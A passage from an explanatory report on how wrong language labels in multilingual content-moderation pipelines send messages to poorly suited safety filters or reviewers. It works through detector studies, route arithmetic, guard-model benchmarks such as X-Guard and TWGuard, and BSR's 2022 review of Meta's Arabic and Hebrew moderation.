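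They also tried a method that took less effort. They used langid.py to label 2.2 million new tweets, then trained a second copy on the labels with a confidence of at least 98%. Recall rose only to 89.4%. Langid.py had confidently labelled many English tweets as non-English, so the new copy reproduced the same errors. A router that sends only low-confidence messages to a fallback would miss errors like these, because the wrong labels came with high confidence.

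Even the retrained detector did much better on English tweets from some countries than from others. It recognised 96.8% of those from the United States but 76.4% of the 161 from Indonesia.

Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, found a way to correct labels without reading every tweet. If an author had at least 20 tweets and a detector gave 95% of them the same language, they assumed that the author wrote only in that language and relabelled the rest. A Nigerian author's mostly standard tweets could therefore correct the label on one like "R u a wizard or wat gan sef". The method changed the labels of 9.1 million of 97.8 million tweets. When the team checked 500 disagreements by hand, the detector had been wrong in 98.6%. But an author whose dialect the detector usually mislabels will never reach 95%,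 so the method probably leaves out some of the people who need it most.

The team trained a neural detector called EquiLID on these tweets, the African-American English tweets from 2016, slang dictionaries, religious texts and Wikipedia. They then collected 984,000 tweets containing health-related words from cities in 25 countries. Nearly all were in English. Langid.py and CLD2, an older Google detector, recognised a smaller share of them as English in countries that ranked lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. EquiLID improved recall by 23.9% for Nigeria and 17.4% for India.

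EquiLID's advantage over langid.py probably comes more from its training text than from its neural network. On a benchmark of tweets in 70 languages, langid.py as distributed had an F1 of 0.378 when every language counted equally and 0.769 when every tweet did, while EquiLID scored 0.920 and 0.905. An earlier team had raised langid.py's F1 to 0.879, close to EquiLID's scores, just by retraining it on tweets from the same benchmark.

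All these results are from 2016 and 2017, and later checks used different kinds of text. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a collection of text for training language models, reports a test of a fastText detector on spoken and written English from nine countries. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector recognised every document as English. That result is encouraging, but a whole document gives a detector far more evidence than a five-word tweet.

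*AboutMe* (2024) found a larger difference between regions. In a collection of English web pages, CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages did contain other languages, so the ratio overstates the error. Neither check used short messages in African-American English, so they don't show whether the gaps found in 2017 have closed. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani found that newer detectors still do at least 14 points worse on tweets than on clean text, so informal writing probably remains a weak point.

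### Sentences that belong to several varieties

Training on more varied text did little to reduce some of EquiLID's errors. On the 70-language benchmark, it mislabelled 909 tweets. In 374 of those cases it confused closely related languages, including 177 Bosnian tweets that it labelled Croatian. One of these was "Sočni čokoladni biskvit recept" ("juicy chocolate biscuit recipe"), which is written the same way in both languages. "Croatian" counted as a mistake only because the benchmark's only label for the tweet was Bosnian.

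Many Arabic sentences are the same in several dialects. In a collection of translations into Arabic dialects, "Where is the station?" has the same translation for twelve countries, from Tunisia to Oman. If a test accepts only one of the twelve as correct, even the best possible detector would have to guess, and it would be marked wrong eleven times out of twelve on average.

Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, worked out how much this limits a detector's score. Let P<sub>n</sub> be the share of test sentences that are valid in exactly *n* dialects. A detector that always picks a valid dialect, but can't know which one the test has listed, will on average match the listed label for one in *n* of those sentences. The highest accuracy it can expect is therefore

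A<sub>max</sub> = P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub>/2 + P<sub>3</sub>/3 + …

If 60% of the sentences are valid in one dialect and 40% in two, the limit is 60% + 20%, or 80%.

A transformer trained to choose among 18 national dialects matched the listed label for 50.7% of test tweets. Native speakers of seven of these dialects then read 490 tweets that the model had assigned to their dialect but the test set had labeled as another. They accepted 325, about two thirds, as valid in their dialect. Counting those as correct raised the model's average F1 across the seven dialects from 0.56 to 0.72.

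Two thirds may be too high. Keleg and Magdy mention earlier findings that people tend to claim sentences for their own dialect, and the volunteers only had to say whether a tweet was valid in theirs. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the tweets were also valid in a third or fourth dialect, or how many of the model's "correct" answers had alternatives. The rate also varied a lot between readers. The Saudi reader accepted 97 of 132 tweets, and the Sudanese reader accepted 5 of 12.

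Keleg and Magdy recommend replacing the single choice with a separate yes-or-no question for each dialect, answered by speakers of that dialect. In a safety pipeline, the distinction matters only if it changes how a message is handled. A router can ignore the difference between Bosnian and Croatian if both go to the same filter. When they go to different reviewers, either reviewer can handle a message that is valid in both languages, but a detector that has to choose one language may also mislabel clearly Bosnian messages as Croatian and send them to the wrong reviewer.

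### Merging labels and combining detectors

*OpenLID-v3* describes both problems, missing varieties and overlapping ones, in sorting web text. The previous detector had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in Latin letters, which many people use in everyday writing, so it labelled such text Bosnian or Croatian. Annotators who inspected the resulting collection found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian.

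Text without a suitable label can also collect under an unrelated one. The team calls such a label a "trash bin", and in their collection it was Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy. Some of the mislabelled text was in Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language that the detector had no label for. A trash-bin label would be a serious problem in routing, because the router would send the Ligurian filter broken encodings, computer code and messages in languages its developers had never considered.

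The new version adds labels for Latin-script Serbian, Francoprovençal, and text that isn't language. It also merges eight varieties of Arabic into one label, two of Persian into another, and Bambara with the closely related Dyula. Merging is harmless for a service with one Arabic filter, but a platform that assigns Moroccan and Iraqi posts to different reviewers could no longer use the labels to distinguish them.

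The changes helped most where the old detector had been worst. On collections of tweets from about 120 users in the region, the old version labelled 80% of the non-Bosnian users as Bosnian, and the new version labelled 23% of them that way. For Bosnian, precision (the share of texts given a label that belong to it) rose from 17% to 37%, while recall fell from 90% to 76%. On FLORES+, a later version of the clean benchmark FLORES, average F1 slipped from 98.1 to 97.7, so a builder who looked only at that average would have seen no reason to upgrade.

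The team also tried accepting a label only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed on it. The table shows the effect on precision and recall, in per cent.

| Test text | OpenLID-v3 precision | OpenLID-v3 recall | Both agree, precision | Both agree, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian, parliamentary debates | 87.5 | 79.2 | 89.3 | 77.2 |
| Serbian in Latin letters, parliamentary debates | 95.0 | 53.8 | 98.4 | 28.8 |
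| Norwegian Nynorsk, clean sentences | 89.7 | 84.6 | 97.4 | 79.6 |
| Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian | 96.5 | 74.2 | 98.5 | 69.0 |

Precision rises in every row, but some languages lose many more correctly labelled sentences than others. For Serbian, nearly half are lost. In the last row, Venetian loses 45% of its samples, while Ligurian and Friulian keep roughly all of theirs. On the tweets from Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian users, the two detectors never agreed, so the combination returned no label for any user, and a safety pipeline would have had to use its fallback for all of them.

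Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the text fit more than one label. In Norwegian, an annotator found that 40% of a set of Nynorsk samples were also valid Bokmål, the other written standard. When the team sorted samples of errors from the parliamentary debates by cause, about 20% of the texts had nothing to distinguish Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, a much smaller share than the two thirds that Keleg and Magdy's readers accepted in Arabic. Another 22% had clear markers of the right language but still got the wrong label.

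A further 23% of the errors came from loose, colloquial sentences with little punctuation, which were usually mislabeled as "not a language". Angry messages are often written this way. If a router discards everything with that label as noise, a threat could never reach the filter.

### The arithmetic of rare languages

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are in language L. Its detector has 90% recall for L and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it correctly labels 90 of the 100 messages in L and mislabels about 1,000 of the other 999,900 as L. The filter for L therefore receives about 1,090 messages, of which only 90, or 8.3%, are in L.

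In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and π the share of messages in L,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same detector looks very different as L becomes more common:

| Messages in L per million | Correctly labelled L | Wrongly labelled L | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

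The bottom row is like a benchmark with equal amounts of text in L and in other languages. To reach 90% precision in the top row, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.001%. The platform might never notice the problem, since the thousand mislabeled messages are only a thousandth of its traffic, but eleven out of twelve messages in an L reviewer's queue would be in some other language.

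In a 2020 study of web text, *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell and colleagues built a detector with a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data. When they used it to collect text from the web and checked the results by hand, median precision was 5%, according to *OpenLID-v3*. Dent and colleagues repeat one of the study's calculations, in which a detector finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in a rare language, but a false positive rate of 0.01% across 100 billion web documents adds 10 million wrong ones. In a 2022 audit of web-crawled datasets, Kreutzer and colleagues also showed that detectors with the best benchmark scores often perform poorly on noisy web text.

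A detector with high overall accuracy can still put many stray messages in some labels' queues, because its errors collect under related languages and trash-bin labels. *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification* (2025) describes a detector for 2,034 languages that is 94.41% accurate. If its errors were spread evenly over all the wrong labels, each label's false positive rate would be about 0.003%, and L would get roughly 27 stray messages per million instead of 1,000.

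### Which languages are plausible here?

Dent and colleagues argue that researchers have made the problem harder than it needs to be by asking detectors to name a language from the text alone. They start from Bayes' rule, under which the best label for a text *X* is the language ℓ with the highest value of

P(X | ℓ) × P(ℓ)

The first factor is how well the text fits the language, called the likelihood. The second, called the prior, is how probable the language was before anyone looked at the text. In one example, English has a prior of 0.40 and a rare language has a prior of 0.000001. The text fits the rare language a hundred times better, with a likelihood of 0.01 against 0.0001 for English. But multiplying the two factors gives 0.00004 for English and 0.00000001 for the rare language, so English still scores 4,000 times higher.

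Developers often respond by giving rare languages a larger share of the training text. This raises their effective prior everywhere, even where nobody writes them, which produces the false positives calculated above. Leaving a language out avoids those false positives but sets its prior to zero. Louisiana Creole, which Google Translate mislabeled as Bambara, is missing from the label sets of the leading detectors. It has only a few thousand speakers, but it is one of the two main languages in online groups that aim to revive it. If half the messages in such a group were in Creole and half in English, the two languages would have equal priors, and a text that fits Creole a hundred times better than English would get the right label.

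Dent and colleagues therefore propose local priors, based on signals such as the user's interface language, earlier messages or the source of a document. A "hard gate" removes implausible languages from the list, while a "soft gate" only lowers their probability. CLD2 accepted such hints, including the expected language or a website's country domain. FastText and CLD3 have no simple way to use them, and restricting their softmax to a few languages can make the results unstable.

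Suppose the platform can pick out 10,000 messages from communities where people write L, and these include 95 of the 100 messages in L. With the same detector and a hard gate that allows the label L only for these messages, the filter for L receives about 86 messages in L and 10 in other languages, so precision rises from 8% to about 90%. But the other five messages in L can never get the right label. A soft gate could label some of them correctly but would let in more false positives.

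Dent and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment to show that local priors work in practice. They acknowledge that very similar varieties would remain hard to separate and that using information about communities raises privacy concerns. As evidence that the older problems persist, they point to a recent shared task (a research competition) on identifying languages in web text, citing Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, who found that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages.

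Some of the obstacles are commercial. Dent and colleagues argue that once a platform shows it can recognise a language, its users may expect moderation and abuse detection in that language too, which can cost far more than the detector. They would like platforms to treat recognition and support as separate, so that a service could recognise Louisiana Creole without promising to support it fully. A router could then send Louisiana Creole messages to a fallback chosen for unsupported languages. At present, it may treat them as French or Bambara and send them to a filter for that language.

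## How does a wrong language label change the safety decision?

A wrong language label causes harm only if it sends a message to a filter that misjudges it. If a detector labels a threat in Louisiana Creole as French, the threat gets through only if the French filter misses it, and the two languages share enough words that the filter may well catch it. The total harm depends on how many messages go to the wrong filters and how often those filters misjudge them.

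### Adding up the routes

Let w<sub>r</sub> be the share of harmful messages that the router sends down route *r*, and m<sub>r</sub> the share of those messages that get through. The miss rate of the whole pipeline is the sum over all routes:

M = Σ<sub>r</sub> w<sub>r</sub> m<sub>r</sub>

A hypothetical service receives 1,000 harmful messages. Its router sends 700 to the right filter and 250 to a wrong one. The other 50 skip filtering because the router has no rule for their language label.

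| Route | Harmful messages | Miss rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right filter | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Wrong filter | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| No filter | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| All routes | 1,000 | 27% | 270 |

With perfect routing, all 1,000 messages would reach the right filter, which would miss 10% of them, or 100. Wrong routes raise the total to 270. Of the 170 added misses, 125 come from the 250 messages sent to the wrong filter, which has a miss rate 50 points higher than the right filter's. The other 45 come from messages that skip filtering. If the builder replaced the wrong filter with one that missed only 20% of those 250 messages, the total would fall to 170, even with the same wrong labels.

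False alarms add up in the same way. If v<sub>r</sub> is the share of harmless messages on each route and f<sub>r</sub> is the share of those that the route flags, the overall false-alarm rate is

F = Σ<sub>r</sub> v<sub>r</sub> f<sub>r</sub>

The shares should be measured separately for harmless messages, because a detector may label them more or less accurately than harmful ones. Suppose the shares are the same, and the right filter flags 2% of harmless messages and the wrong one flags 12%. The service then flags 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 12% + 0.05 × 0%, or 4.4%, of harmless messages, compared with 2% under perfect routing. If it also receives 999,000 harmless messages, it flags about 24,000 more of them than it would with perfect routing.

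A filter for the wrong language can also recognize so little of a text that it flags almost nothing. If it flagged only 0.4% of the harmless messages it received, the overall false-alarm rate would be 1.5%, lower than with perfect routing. A service that judged its pipeline by complaints from wrongly blocked users would then mistake the bad routing for an improvement.

### Why stage accuracies cannot simply be multiplied

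Builders often know how accurate each stage is but have never tested the stages together. Multiplying the stages' accuracies may give a wrong estimate for the whole pipeline. For example, if the detector is right 84% of the time and the right filter catches 86% of harmful messages, the pipeline won't necessarily catch 72%.

A message sent to the wrong filter can still get the right verdict. In the example above, the wrong filter catches 40% of the harmful messages it receives, but the multiplication wrongly counts all of these as failures.

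The other problem is that the same texts may be hard for both stages. The probability that both succeed is

P(right label and right verdict) = P(right label) × P(right verdict, given the right label)

Multiplying the two overall accuracies gives the correct answer only if the filter does equally well on messages that the detector labels correctly and messages that it doesn't. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harmful messages mix languages or use a dialect, and both stages find these harder:

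| | Standard text | Mixed or dialect text | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Detector labels correctly | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Right filter would catch | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Correctly labelled and caught | 722 | 40 | 762 |

Both stages actually succeed on 76% of messages, so multiplying their success rates made the pipeline look worse than it is. Fewer messages are affected in total when the two stages fail on the same ones. But those failures fall mostly on mixed or dialect messages, where both stages succeed only 20% of the time, compared with 90% for standard messages.

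The overlap also limits what better routing can achieve. Of the 160 messages the detector mislabels, 120 are mixed or in dialect. If all 160 had reached the right filter, it would have caught 98, or 61%, compared with 86% overall. The first example's figure of 100 misses with perfect routing also assumes that the right filter would miss only 10% of the misrouted messages. If it would miss 30% of them, 160 messages would still get through with perfect routing, and wrong routes would account for 110 of the 270 misses instead of 170.

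Some overlap is likely in practice, because detectors and filters both learn from text and both have little of it for the same languages.

### X-Guard, a pipeline with published results

X-Guard, the multilingual guard built by Upadhayay and Behzadan, has two main routes. If its detector labels a message English, the message goes straight to a 3-billion-parameter safety model, which writes a short assessment and then a verdict. Any other message first goes through a model that translates it into English. The most harmful labelling error is probably marking a non-English message as English, because the safety model then receives it untranslated. Confusing two non-English languages may matter less, since the same model translates all of them.

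In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), translating text before running a fixed classifier gave better results than running the same classifier on the original text in 12 of 16 languages. However, translation mistakes can cause classification mistakes, which *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes as a particular problem for dialects and mixed text. A translation can also hide toxic content or add some that wasn't in the original.

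To test X-Guard, Upadhayay and Behzadan took 500 responses from a language model without safety training. A jury of other AI models classified each response, which counted as unsafe if at least two of them labeled it unsafe. This gave 273 unsafe responses and 227 safe ones. They then used machine translation to produce versions in 132 languages, more than 65,000 texts in all, and ran them through the detector, the translator and the safety model in turn.

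X-Guard's accuracy was 97.20% in English and 70.38% across the 132 languages. The detailed results imply that the miss rate rose from about 4% to 35%, and the false-alarm rate from about 1% to 23%. Among the 132 languages, accuracy was highest in Hindi, at 85.0%, and fell to 54.4% in Bambara and 53.8% in Meitei, a language of north-eastern India. Both of those scores are slightly below the 54.6% that a program would have scored by calling every text unsafe.

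Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They built their translator from a model that covered about 50 languages and trained it further to handle the rest. They measured its output with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference from 0 to 100. The average was 39.7 for the languages that the original model covered and 19.1 for the others. A poor translation doesn't always change the verdict. X-Guard mistranslated part of a message in Maithili, another Indian language, about burning down local government offices, but enough of the meaning survived for the safety model to classify it as unsafe.

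Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a separate error rate for the detector, so readers can't tell how much of the 27-point drop in accuracy comes from wrong labels, translation or the safety model. Wrong labels may have contributed little in widely used languages, because the test texts were clean and each was in a single language. That is harder to assume for Bambara, which OpenLID-v3 merges with Dyula. Real messages with slang, dialect or mixed languages would be harder for both the detector and the translator, so the test probably understates the errors users would meet.

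### What the wrong filter costs

In the route formula, the harm from a wrong label is the difference in performance between two filters on the same text. Comparing one filter's scores across languages doesn't measure this directly. If a filter misses 60% of harmful Arabic messages, sending Arabic to it makes the safety decision worse only when the service has another filter that works better on Arabic.

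Upadhayay and Behzadan also ran Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on their test texts in the languages it supports. Their results can be used to estimate how much a wrong label would reduce accuracy in a service that runs both filters and sends each language to the more accurate one.

| Language of the text | X-Guard accuracy (%) | Llama Guard 3 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
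| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |

Such a service would send Spanish to Llama Guard and Portuguese to X-Guard. Expected accuracy falls by 9.8 points if the detector labels a Spanish message Portuguese, but by only 1.4 points if it labels a Portuguese message Spanish. A detector's overall error rate would count the two mistakes equally, although the first reduces accuracy seven times as much. The exact figures are uncertain because both filters had an advantage on this test. X-Guard was trained on verdicts by the same kind of jury, and the jury included an earlier version of Llama Guard.

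The differences between filters can be much larger on text that people wrote to be difficult. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on cases that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, resembled hate on the surface. The table gives results for three of the systems: an ordinary toxicity classifier and two newer filters built on language models, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard.

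| Language of the text | Classifier: missed / flagged (%) | Qwen3Guard 8B: missed / flagged (%) | PolyGuard: missed / flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 / 51.8 | 8.6 / 26.2 | 0.7 / 60.7 |
| German | 40.0 / 51.8 | 15.9 / 31.0 | 5.5 / 65.4 |
| Arabic | 51.7 / 43.9 | 63.4 / 28.7 | 15.9 / 69.0 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 18.6 / 57.7 | 77.1 / 19.9 | 40.0 / 56.7 |

In each cell, the first number is the share of hateful cases missed and the second is the share of harmless cases flagged. PolyGuard misses far fewer hateful cases than the classifier in English, but more than twice as many in romanised Hindi. If a service uses PolyGuard for English and the classifier for romanised Hindi, mislabelling a romanised Hindi message as English raises the expected miss rate from 18.6% to 40.0%, while the false-alarm rate hardly changes. This mistake is plausible because detectors often fail on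 romanised text.

The fifth system, a list of offensive words, missed every hateful case in romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script. A router could correctly label such a message "Hindi" and send it to the Hindi word list, and the list would still miss it. The list also flagged none of the harmless cases, so it had the lowest false-alarm rate of any system in any language.

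Sabadin and colleagues gave the texts directly to each system without a language detector or router, so these results show weak filters, not routing errors. The cases were deliberately hard, and error rates on ordinary traffic would be lower. The test had only about 20 sentence templates for hateful cases in each language, so chance would produce large differences between languages. Even a filter that served every language equally would be expected to show a gap of 23.5 points between its best and worst languages. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in missed hate between English and romanised Hindi was 68.6 points, so chance can't explain most of it. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in the paper's broader argument that filters rely too much on vocabulary.

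Larger models didn't help every language. From the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model to the 8-billion-parameter one, the miss rate fell from 15.0% to 8.6% in English but rose from 49.7% to 63.4% in Arabic. Upgrading a filter based on its English results could therefore make filtering worse in other languages.

### When the right label is too broad

A correct label can also send text to a poorly suited filter if it covers several varieties of a language. For example, "媳婦" usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. Many people in Taiwan also mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien, another Chinese language. A router can't separate these messages from text written in Beijing if the detector labels both "Chinese".

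Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 examples from Taiwan, including chatbot requests and posts from a popular discussion board. They compared the original with the fine-tuned version, TWGuard, on 665 other examples from the same collection. Llama Guard missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts (43.6%), while TWGuard missed about 6%. The false-alarm rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%.

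About 69% of the prompts that Llama Guard missed phrased an insult or provocation as a casual question, a local style of gossip. Qwen3Guard had the opposite problem, wrongly flagging 21 of the 532 safe prompts in its stricter setting. Of those 21, 18 were about politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which Chu and colleagues' annotators considered ordinary political discussion.

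The route formula gives a rough estimate of how much a broad label could raise the miss rate. Suppose a service runs both TWGuard and the original Llama Guard, and its detector sends 30% of harmful Taiwanese messages to Llama Guard because it fails to recognise them as Taiwanese. The overall miss rate is then 0.70 × 6.0% + 0.30 × 43.6%, or about 17%, almost three times the rate for TWGuard alone. This assumes that the misrouted messages are typical. They may instead be the ones with the fewest local expressions, in which case Llama Guard might miss fewer than 43.6% of them.

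Chu and colleagues tested the filters without a router. The comparison also favours TWGuard, because its training and test examples came from the same sources and followed the same labelling rules. Even so, the gap is large enough that a service with many users in Taiwan has good reason to check whether its language labels are specific enough.

### Changing only the language

In most of these tests, the text changes along with the language, so some of the difference between languages may come from the examples themselves. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, a study of guards that check each step an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email or making a payment, before the agent takes it. Using 1,220 steps with known labels, they translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and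 left the proposed step, the earlier steps and the correct verdict unchanged.

Another version of the request had only small spacing changes, to measure how often a guard's verdict changes for no good reason. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed the verdict more often than the spacing changes did, by 1.5 percentage points, and translation into Amharic did so by 4.4 points. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it.

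The kind of error varied with the size of the guard. Every significant rise in missed attacks was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, whose miss rate rose from 46.0% to 53.4% when the request was in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended instead to block more safe steps, by up to 5.0 percentage points. The verdicts of the strongest commercial models barely changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, even when the researchers removed the user's request, because the agent's earlier steps contained everything it needed.

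The effect on a single request can be much larger than the average. For a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, one guard, TS-Guard, blocked 12% of the agent's steps in English and 92% in Turkish. The agent would have been almost unusable for someone making that request in Turkish, although TS-Guard's overall false-alarm rate was only 2.8 points higher in Turkish than in English.

The experiment isolates the effect of language on a guard, but it isn't evidence of routing errors, because a request's language never changed which guard received it. The results do suggest how much the choice of guard could matter. With English requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 2.3% of unsafe steps and Nemotron Nano 9B missed 46.0%. If a router mistakenly sent requests to Nemotron instead of Gemini, the miss rate would rise by almost 44 percentage points, about six times the largest effect of translation.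 Language would probably have a greater effect on an ordinary filter, which has to judge the foreign text itself, than on these guards, which could still read the agent's steps in English.

### From the label to the verdict

No published study appears to measure the whole sequence from a wrong language label to the resulting route to a changed safety verdict. The closest experiment tests what happens when a system tuned for English receives mixed-language text. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) converted English posts labelled as hateful or not into mixed Tamil and English and into Tamil alone. After removing poor conversions, they had 3,017 test posts in each form.

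Their filter, a multilingual model trained on the English posts, scores each text for hate. The system allows posts that score below 0.031, flags those above 0.80 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The team chose these thresholds on English text to minimize human review while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of the others. They then applied the same thresholds to all three versions.

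| Version | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixed Tamil and English | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

About 27% of posts got a different decision when the text was mixed, and 56% did when it was in Tamil. Yet the system allowed fewer hateful posts in both cases. It allowed only posts with very low scores, and unfamiliar text often received a middling score, so more of it went to reviewers. A service with a single threshold of 0.5 and no reviewers might instead have let more hateful posts through because of the same uncertain scores.

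Another filter in the experiment, MetaHateBERT, changed its decision on 61% of posts, and the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. A third, HateBERT, never changed a decision, but only because it sent every post to review in both versions. Consistent decisions are therefore a poor sign of quality unless error rates and the number of reviews are also acceptable.

The experiment resembles a routing error in which a detector labels every mixed-language message English and the router applies the English thresholds. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues measured the error rates on this wrong route, but they didn't use a detector, so they couldn't measure the share of messages that would take it. They also had no filter tuned for mixed-language text, so they couldn't measure the error rates on the right route. A program generated the mixed-language posts, which may differ from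 what bilingual people write.

*PolyRoute* (2026) tests how accurately models route customer messages in twelve languages and in mixed text to support departments such as billing and technical help. Of the 73 errors that one multilingual model made, 54 involved "other", the category for messages that fit nowhere else. If a safety router made similar mistakes, much of the damage would depend on which filter the builder had assigned to that category.

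Speech recognition researchers have already made the kind of comparison that is missing for safety. *Project MOSLA* (2024), a collection of recorded language lessons, includes a pipeline that identifies the language of each utterance and uses that label to guide transcription. The team measured transcription errors with the true labels and with the pipeline's, keeping the correct division into utterances both times. In the three sets of results, the pipeline's labels were wrong for 4%, 3% and 5% of the time, and using them raised the share of wrong characters by 5, 0 and 1 percentage points respectively, so the set with the most labelling errors did not have the largest increase in transcription errors.

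The same comparison would be straightforward for X-Guard, because Upadhayay and Behzadan produced their test texts by translating 500 responses and so knew the true language of each text. Running the texts again with those languages instead of the detector's labels would show how many verdicts the detector's errors had changed.

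## What happened when platforms sent posts to reviewers by language?

On large platforms, a router may also choose which human reviewer sees a post. The best-documented case involves Arabic on Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. Spoken Arabic differs so much between countries that a reviewer from Morocco may misread a post from Gaza.

Facebook's internal documents contained signs of this problem in 2021. The Inverell Times, an Australian newspaper, reported that most of the company's moderators for the Middle East were Moroccans who struggled with Arabic's thirty or so dialects. Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reported that Facebook had found errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. The error rate for all Arabic takedowns was probably lower, because people whose harmless posts were removed had more reason to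 appeal than people who had broken the rules.

### BSR's review of May 2021

In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to protests and then to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech and leaving up antisemitic posts and incitement. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to do the study, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

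BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, and examined individual removals and account restrictions. It also analysed Meta's data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from the region, including human and automated decisions. These data showed how often Meta had acted, but nobody knew how much rule-breaking content each country produced, so BSR couldn't work out how often Meta should have acted. BSR also considered the data too weak to publish in detail, so readers can learn which language fared worse but not by how much.

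Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, relative to the number of speakers, and more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. Both kinds of error occurred in both languages, though. Meta also missed Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis and wrongly removed some Israeli posts.

A wrong removal could also add a strike to the user's account. Strikes made accounts harder to find or pushed their posts lower in other people's feeds. If the user didn't appeal, the strike stayed.

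BSR named two possible causes of the wrong removals in Arabic and advised Meta to investigate both. Posts may not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect, though BSR didn't establish that this had happened. Meta's Arabic classifiers, which look for posts likely to break the rules, may also have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic.

Elsewhere in the review, BSR gave two reasons why this lower accuracy was likely. Palestinian Arabic is less common than some other dialects, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of reviewers who sometimes lacked the necessary language or cultural knowledge. If such a reviewer marks a harmless Palestinian expression as a threat, a classifier may learn to flag that expression. A routing error can therefore lead to wrong decisions even on later posts that the router handles correctly.

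Hebrew posts were easier to route. The language is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so BSR thought reviewers were very likely to understand the words and the context. But Meta had a working classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and not in Hebrew. Its software therefore found fewer harmful Hebrew posts on its own, which correct language labels couldn't fix.

### Routing faults, staff shortages and policy choices

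Better dialect routing could have solved only some of the problems that BSR identified:

| Problem in May 2021 | Type | Would better dialect routing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect | Routing | Yes, if suitable reviewers were free |
| Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic | Filter | Only later, through better training data |
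| Meta had no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech | Missing filter | No |
| Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers for the surge in cases | Staffing | Only slightly |
| Meta banned praise of Hamas, even for its work as a government | Policy | No |
| A block list hid the hashtag #AlAqsa | Human error | No |

Meta was severely short of staff. It had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis, and on peak days cases rose to as much as ten times their usual level.

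The policy problem came from Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, which partly follow American terrorism lists. Hamas is on those lists, so Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break the rules when they discussed their own government. These violations also carried especially heavy penalties. Even a reviewer from Gaza who fully understood a post praising a Hamas official would have had to remove it.

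An outsourced worker for Meta mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a block list, which hid the hashtag from search results. The worker had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, but many people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

BSR found no sign that Meta had intended to treat either group worse, but found several cases of unintentional bias. Sending all Arabic posts to the same pool of reviewers would be an example, since the procedure looks neutral but produces more errors for some dialects. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch (2022) and other groups welcomed the review but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate".

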